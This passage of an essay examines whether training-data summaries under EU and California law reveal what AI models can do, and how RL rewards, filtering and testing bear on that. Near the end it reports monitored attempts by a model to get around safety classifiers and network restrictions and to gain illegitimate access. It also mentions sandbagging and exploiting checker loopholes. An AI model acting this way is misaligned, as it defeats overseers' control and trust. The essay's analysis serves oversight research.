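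This is good evidence that the models had learned a procedure from many documents and were not looking up answers. It also fits the results on RL, where pretraining supplies methods that rewards then make more reliable. However, the sample of 2.5 billion tokens is a small part of the models' training data and could be missing the most important documents. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely because the documents they found were so relevant.

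In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) object that earlier studies, including the one by Ruis and colleagues, did not check whether high-scoring pretraining documents had the property that mattered. A document might score highly because it shares some other feature with the question. Ruis and colleagues did test their scores by removing influential examples and retraining, but only with fine-tuning data.

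Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact. They checked whether influence functions gave those sentences high scores. On average, the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the construction or fact. The researchers also cite work in which an ordinary keyword search was better than an influence method at finding documents that stated a fact.

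Sometimes a learned ability may not come from any particular document. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from a model's training text. The model still learned to handle such phrases, apparently from related constructions. To trace this ability to the training text, a researcher would have to find many sentences that each contributed a little, none of which contained such a phrase.

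Ruis and colleagues traced the models' answers only to pretraining text, although Cohere had also fine-tuned the models. They expected fine-tuning mainly to strengthen abilities the models already had. The same calculation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero might find web pages that show how to check an equation, but it would miss whatever the model learned during RL.

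## Whether a list of sources still says what a model can do

OpenAI could trace ChatGPT's goblins to a reward because it had the rollouts and their scores. Outsiders have to rely on what a company publishes, and two laws now set a minimum for what it must disclose. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained each new model on. California has required a similar document since January 2026. For most commercial models, these documents are the closest thing the public has to a list of sources.

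### What the laws are for

Legislators did not write either law to describe what models can do. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists five purposes for the EU summary. The first is copyright, since finding its website on the list can help a newspaper enforce its rights. The others are protecting personal data, letting companies that build on a model check how diverse its data are, supporting research, and making the market more open. A developer that publishes no summary risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's answers to common questions.

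Of these purposes, research is the most relevant to what a model can do, because the Commission hopes academics will use the summaries to evaluate a model's limitations and risks. California's law also had an aim beyond copyright. Its main sponsor, Jacqui Irwin, wanted consumers to be able to judge how much to trust an AI system and to compare it with competitors, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

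The available lists of training sources are meant to address copyright, so it would be unfair to criticise them for failing to predict test results. Their limits still matter, because people use them to judge what a model can do.

### Where rollouts and rewards fit in the European template

The European template covers every stage of training, so a developer can't leave out RL altogether. The developer has to name large public datasets, list the top 10% of domains by amount of scraped content, and put the total amount of text in one of three ranges, the highest of which is more than 10 trillion tokens. It does not have to say what proportion of the text came from each source. In Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiment, RL could build on a subject that made up 1% of the text, but not on one that made up 0.1%.

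Synthetic data has its own section. The European Commission defines it as data made for training a model "directly on the outputs of another AI model". Its examples are distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, and reinforcement learning with feedback from an AI judge. The developer must name any model on the market that produced such data and give some information about any that are not on the market, including its own unreleased models.

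On a literal reading, the main ingredients of training fit into the template like this:

| Used in training | Place in the template |
|---|---|
| Web pages the developer scraped | Scraped data, with the main domains |
| Solutions written by a different model | Synthetic data |
| Feedback from an AI judge | Synthetic data |
| Tasks bought from a supplier | Private datasets, in general terms |
| Tasks written by hired experts | Other sources, in a short description |
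| The model's own rollouts | Unclear, perhaps other sources |
| Programs that check answers and set rewards | None |

The word "another" makes rollouts hard to classify. DeepSeek-R1 learned from rewritten solutions by R1-Zero, a different model, so those solutions would count as synthetic data, but the rollouts that R1-Zero generated for its own training would not. In STaR, each round trains the original base model on attempts by the version from the previous round, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether that version is "another" model.

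Two other parts of the template suggest that rollouts should be included. The template's first question about synthetic data is whether the developer created any AI-generated data to train the model. Read alone, that would cover rollouts. The final section is for data that fits nowhere else, and its examples include "human generated data through reinforcement learning". A thorough developer could describe rollouts there in a sentence or two, but would not have to say how many there were or which ones earned a reward.

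This wording makes sense for copyright. A model's own attempts bring in no new author whose rights need protecting, but text from another model might, since a developer could avoid naming a source by passing it through a second model first. The Commission says it asks about the other model's training data partly to prevent this.

The figure for size also excludes rollouts, because it describes the data before training begins. A model could generate more text during RL than it read in pretraining without changing the figure. Developers may also leave out datasets that change over time.

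The template has no place to describe reward functions. Its section on data processing covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content, but expressly excludes data choices meant to make the model more capable. The Commission says it wanted to protect confidential information about how developers select data and train their models, so the omission was at least partly deliberate.

A developer has to revise its summary when it trains a model on additional data that would change the summary's contents. More RL on the same tasks might not require a revision, although 300 extra steps can change which problems a model solves. Versions of a model can share one summary if the contents would be identical, so two models with the same summary may have quite different abilities.

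### What OpenAI and Anthropic told the EU

OpenAI's seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens and names one public dataset, Common Crawl. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the sources of synthetic data. It adds that specialised models, some from other companies, generated examples for purposes such as reasoning, coding and safety. Experienced professionals also created data that represents real office work.

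The summary does not mention RL, rollouts or rewards, and it gives little detail about documents. For example, one of Astra's proofs about sphere packing depends on an argument from a 2016 paper. The summary lists academic repositories among the crawled sources, but that is not enough to tell whether Astra was trained on that paper.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for its model Claude Opus 5, lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" as part of the training text. The prompts are tasks, or parts of them, and the preference data record which of several answers a judge preferred. Anthropic's notice on model training describes how human reviewers evaluate several responses to the same prompt. The Opus 5 summary gives no information about verifiable rewards, which need no reviewer. It also identifies the models that produced synthetic data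 only by type, such as "large language models".

Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin have graded these documents. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out 242 checks, 28 of them on synthetic and other data. In January the researchers found only five documents to grade, none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. By August there were many more, and AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most summaries earned a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Opus 5's summary got a C and a D+, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

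Summaries can be specific. Blankvoort and colleagues gave the one for Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. However, their grades reflect how well a developer has filled in the template. A summary could get full marks without listing any reward functions, because the template has no field for them.

The missing summaries matter for distillation too. A developer that trains on another model's answers is supposed to link to that model's summary if one exists. The AI Accountability Lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. *Marathoner*'s small model learned from attempts by Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese developer, Moonshot. A reader who wanted to know what Kimi K3 had learned from probably couldn't find out.

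### California's twelve items

California's *Civil Code section 3111* (AB 2013) requires a "high-level summary" of the training datasets that covers twelve items, the last of which is whether the developer used synthetic data generation. The developer may explain what the synthetic data were for, but doesn't have to. Rollouts are surely synthetic data in the everyday sense, but a developer that has already answered yes because it used another model's text doesn't have to add anything about them.

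Two other items could cover tasks. They require developers to describe how their datasets serve the system's intended purpose and what types of labels the datasets contain. A set of mathematics problems with an answer key would fall under both items, as long as the developer counts it as a dataset. None of the twelve items covers the program that compares a model's answer with the key.

The law's supporters seem to have had a simpler use of synthetic data in mind. TCAI's *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom’s desk* quotes one who speaks of synthetic data used "to fill gaps in data sources". That phrase fits sentences generated in a language with few books, but a rollout is generated to find out which attempts work.

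OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in a few paragraphs. It says only that OpenAI also uses synthetic data. It describes the purpose of the data as helping the systems "better understand human language and the world", which would be equally true of a base model and a model trained with RL for months.

Anthropic's filing is longer. The law firm Goodwin compares the two filings in *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) and describes Anthropic's as more structured, but notes that neither company names specific datasets. Johnston's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* reports that Anthropic lists four types of data: text, images, human preferences, and safety and adversarial data. Human preferences are again the only type that clearly points to RL. Anthropic also says its datasets contain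 "billions of tokens", which Johnston considers far too low. In its later EU summary, Anthropic reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text alone for Opus 5.

Johnston criticises the law as well as the filing. He thinks the law asks for unimportant details, such as when a developer first used a dataset, and leaves out important ones, such as whether the data included test questions or information about biological weapons, and how the developer filtered such material. These missing details would help a reader interpret a model's test scores or predict what it can do.

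Developers are unlikely to volunteer much more. Goodwin likens the selection and processing of training data to a secret recipe. The AI company xAI has sued California, arguing, among other things, that the law violates the US Constitution by forcing it to give up trade secrets.

### Facts a model has no way to learn

A defender of source lists could argue that a complete list would still show some of a model's limits. A model has almost no chance of learning an arbitrary telephone number from rewards, so it won't know a number it has never read. Ord guesses that RL adds little breadth, and Yue and colleagues found that reward-trained models solved few problems that their base models never solved. Neither was writing about disclosure laws, but if they are right, the documents limit much of what a model can do as well as what it knows.

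The best evidence comes from experiments that removed a topic from the pretraining data. In 2025 several groups filtered out text related to dangerous weapons, including biological ones, and trained models on the rest. The filtered models did worse on questions about the missing topic and about as well as before on other subjects. In some of this work, the gap remained even after substantial further training on the missing material. These results are more convincing than a correlation between sources and scores, because the researchers changed the documents and compared models that were otherwise alike.

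But the limit applies only to what is stored in the model's weights. A filtered model can often use the missing information if someone puts it in the prompt, and a model with a search engine can look it up. The European template doesn't require developers to report material that a model reads while in use, unless the model learns from it. A reader would therefore need to know both what the model was trained on and which tools it has.

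A model can also get facts without documents. It can work some out, such as the output of a short program, and learn others from its environment, as OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents did with the quirks of their simulator. The argument is safest for what Cowsik and colleagues call contingent information, such as the date of a treaty, and only when nothing in the training environments reveals it.

For a large commercial model, the limit is also too loose to help much, because Common Crawl covers so much of the web that listing it rules out very little. A list of what the developer removed would often be more useful. If a filter took out nearly all text on a subject, readers would have a reason to expect the model to be weak there, at least when it has no search tool. The filtering experiments therefore support publishing a list of exclusions more strongly than they support the current lists of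 sources.

The experiments do not show what long RL training would do to a filtered model. They mostly tested what models had learned from text, and the models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones. A model trained without documents on some practical skill might recover part of that skill through rewards for related tasks. Researchers could test this by giving a filtered and an unfiltered model the same RL training.

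### Procedures missing from a complete list

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe had a complete list of the text their word-game model was trained on, which regulators do not have for the models they oversee. Searching that text would not have revealed the shortcuts the model used after RL. This is the strongest case for the opposite view, that even a complete list of sources does not show which procedures a model can carry out.

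A list of sources is even less informative when a model can combine skills. Yuan and colleagues gave Llama 25 string functions, which can form 625 ordered pairs and 15,625 triples. A list of the 25 functions doesn't show which combinations the model can carry out. The list would also be the same for the model that practised on pairs and the one that practised on single functions, although the first was far better at pairs.

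A more recent example comes from computer security. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes the model as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and attributes its skill at them to general improvement. Opus 5 still did better on Anthropic's security tests than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In the release announcement, which Willison quotes, Anthropic says it intentionally avoided training either model on cyber tasks. If this account is accurate, the improvement can't have come from adding security exercises.

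Opus 5's training data came partly from technical documentation and the code-hosting site GitHub, which contain plenty of material on software flaws, and Anthropic did not say that the data lacked such material. The model's better programming and greater persistence could have made this knowledge more useful. The case is therefore good evidence that a skill can improve without practice aimed at it, but it does little to show that the skill had no source in the training text.

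The training text still shaped what models learned through RL, which is the best reply to the view that source lists fail for procedures. In the word game, shortcuts appeared only if the pretraining text had enough runs of contractions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model never learned to work backwards when the worked solutions in its training text only went forwards. These outcomes might have been predictable from a list that recorded the order and proportions of the training text.

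That reply works better in hindsight. Abdulsalam and colleagues had to train several models on different texts to find out that runs mattered. Commercial developers can't repeat such comparisons for every skill of a model trained on trillions of tokens. A detailed list can help researchers guess which procedures a model might learn, but they would have to test the model to find out whether it did.

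### Recording the practice as well as the reading

If rewards can teach a model what documents do not, an obvious remedy is to list the rewards too. The record would cover the tasks, the simulated environments, the checkers, the formulas that turn results into rewards, and copies of the model saved during training. The developer would publish it with tests of the finished model. Nobody quoted so far has proposed all of this, but Johnston wants more detail on filtering, and *Commercial Intent in Human-AI Conversations* calls for evaluating a particular version of a model before drawing conclusions about it.

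Each part would provide information that a list of documents lacks. A description of the tasks would show whether a model had practised security or only ordinary programming. If it included the model's initial success rate on each task, a reader could tell which tasks had been too hard to learn from. The checker's code might reveal loopholes that a model could exploit. The reward formula matters because even a small difference in it can decide the outcome, as partial credit did in Sun and colleagues' robot-sorting puzzles.

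Saved copies of a model would be the most useful evidence of where an ability came from. Researchers could compare a copy from just before RL with the version after RL over hundreds of attempts, as Yue and colleagues did. Outsiders can do this for open models such as Qwen, but not for Opus 5 or Astra.

Developers already use saved copies in this way. Anthropic evaluates several from different points in training, and considers the trend across them, before it decides whether a model has crossed one of its risk thresholds. Publishing more of these intermediate results would be cheaper and safer than publishing the models. Some versions, including one Anthropic calls "helpful-only", have no safeguards, so the company has good reason not to release them.

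If a developer published its tasks and their checkers, competitors could train on them at once and avoid the considerable expense of making good tasks themselves. The tasks would also end up in other models' pretraining text, and later researchers could no longer tell whether a model had learned to solve them through practice or had memorized them. The developer could instead give the records in confidence to a regulator or an outside evaluator. The AI Office, the EU's enforcement body, does not currently plan to check the contents of training data work by work, so it would need a different role and more staff to review such records.

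### Rewards for one thing, learning of another

Even a complete record of rewards shows only what developers rewarded, and a model may learn something else. OpenAI rewarded a nerdy style, and its models began mentioning goblins. The Absolute Zero model practised on code but also improved at mathematics. In the Qwen experiments, random rewards led to better test scores, which nobody would have expected from a description of those rewards.

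Opus 5 shows both the value and the limits of a list of training tasks. If Anthropic had published one, a reader would have seen no security exercises and might have predicted no improvement in security. That prediction would have been wrong about finding weaknesses, where Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that Opus 5 comes close to its stronger model, Mythos 5. It would have been more accurate about exploiting them, where Opus 5 remains far behind. But because these are two different models, the gap in exploitation may have causes other than the missing practice.

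Some of what a model learns also depends on chance. For example, the four AlphaZero runs did not all come to favour the same defence in the Ruy Lopez. Researchers could see this difference in saved rollouts, since those from two of the runs would include many more games with the Berlin defence. They might not be able to tell why the runs differed, because methods for tracing a behaviour to particular rollouts still work poorly.

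### What tests can miss

Testing the finished model avoids these problems, because a test doesn't depend on knowing where an ability came from. Developers already put most of their effort into testing. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 has more than 190 pages, mostly on evaluations, and describes the training process in a few short paragraphs. Its security section covers five sets of tests by Anthropic and more by the UK AI Security Institute. Some of these tests separate finding a weakness from exploiting it, and they revealed a difference between the two that a single score would have hidden.

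But tests find only what somebody thought to look for. KataGo did very well on ordinary tests of strength, and researchers discovered its blind spot for ring-shaped groups only when they trained a second program to beat it.

Even the right test can easily miss rare behaviour. When Anthropic monitored Opus 5 inside the company, it found occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, to gain illegitimate access to a service. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 responses, a test with 1,000 responses has about a 10% chance of catching it, and a test needs about 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance.

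A low score can also reflect the test conditions, such as the prompt template that lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores. A model might also do badly on purpose (*sandbagging*), though Anthropic says its monitoring of Opus 5 found no instances of this. A sound test can therefore prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one, because the model might succeed under other conditions.

A training record can make that second result more informative. Suppose a model fails every question about a certain virus. If the developer had removed nearly all text on the virus and given the model no related tasks, the failures would be fairly good evidence that it lacks the knowledge. If the model had read thousands of papers on the virus, evaluators would have more reason to try other prompts, more attempts or further training before accepting the result. Evaluators can also use the record to decide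 what to test next. If a checker used in training had a known loophole, they would have reason to test whether the model exploits similar loopholes elsewhere. If the model had practiced ordinary programming at length, they would have reason to test security skills that appear nowhere on the task list.
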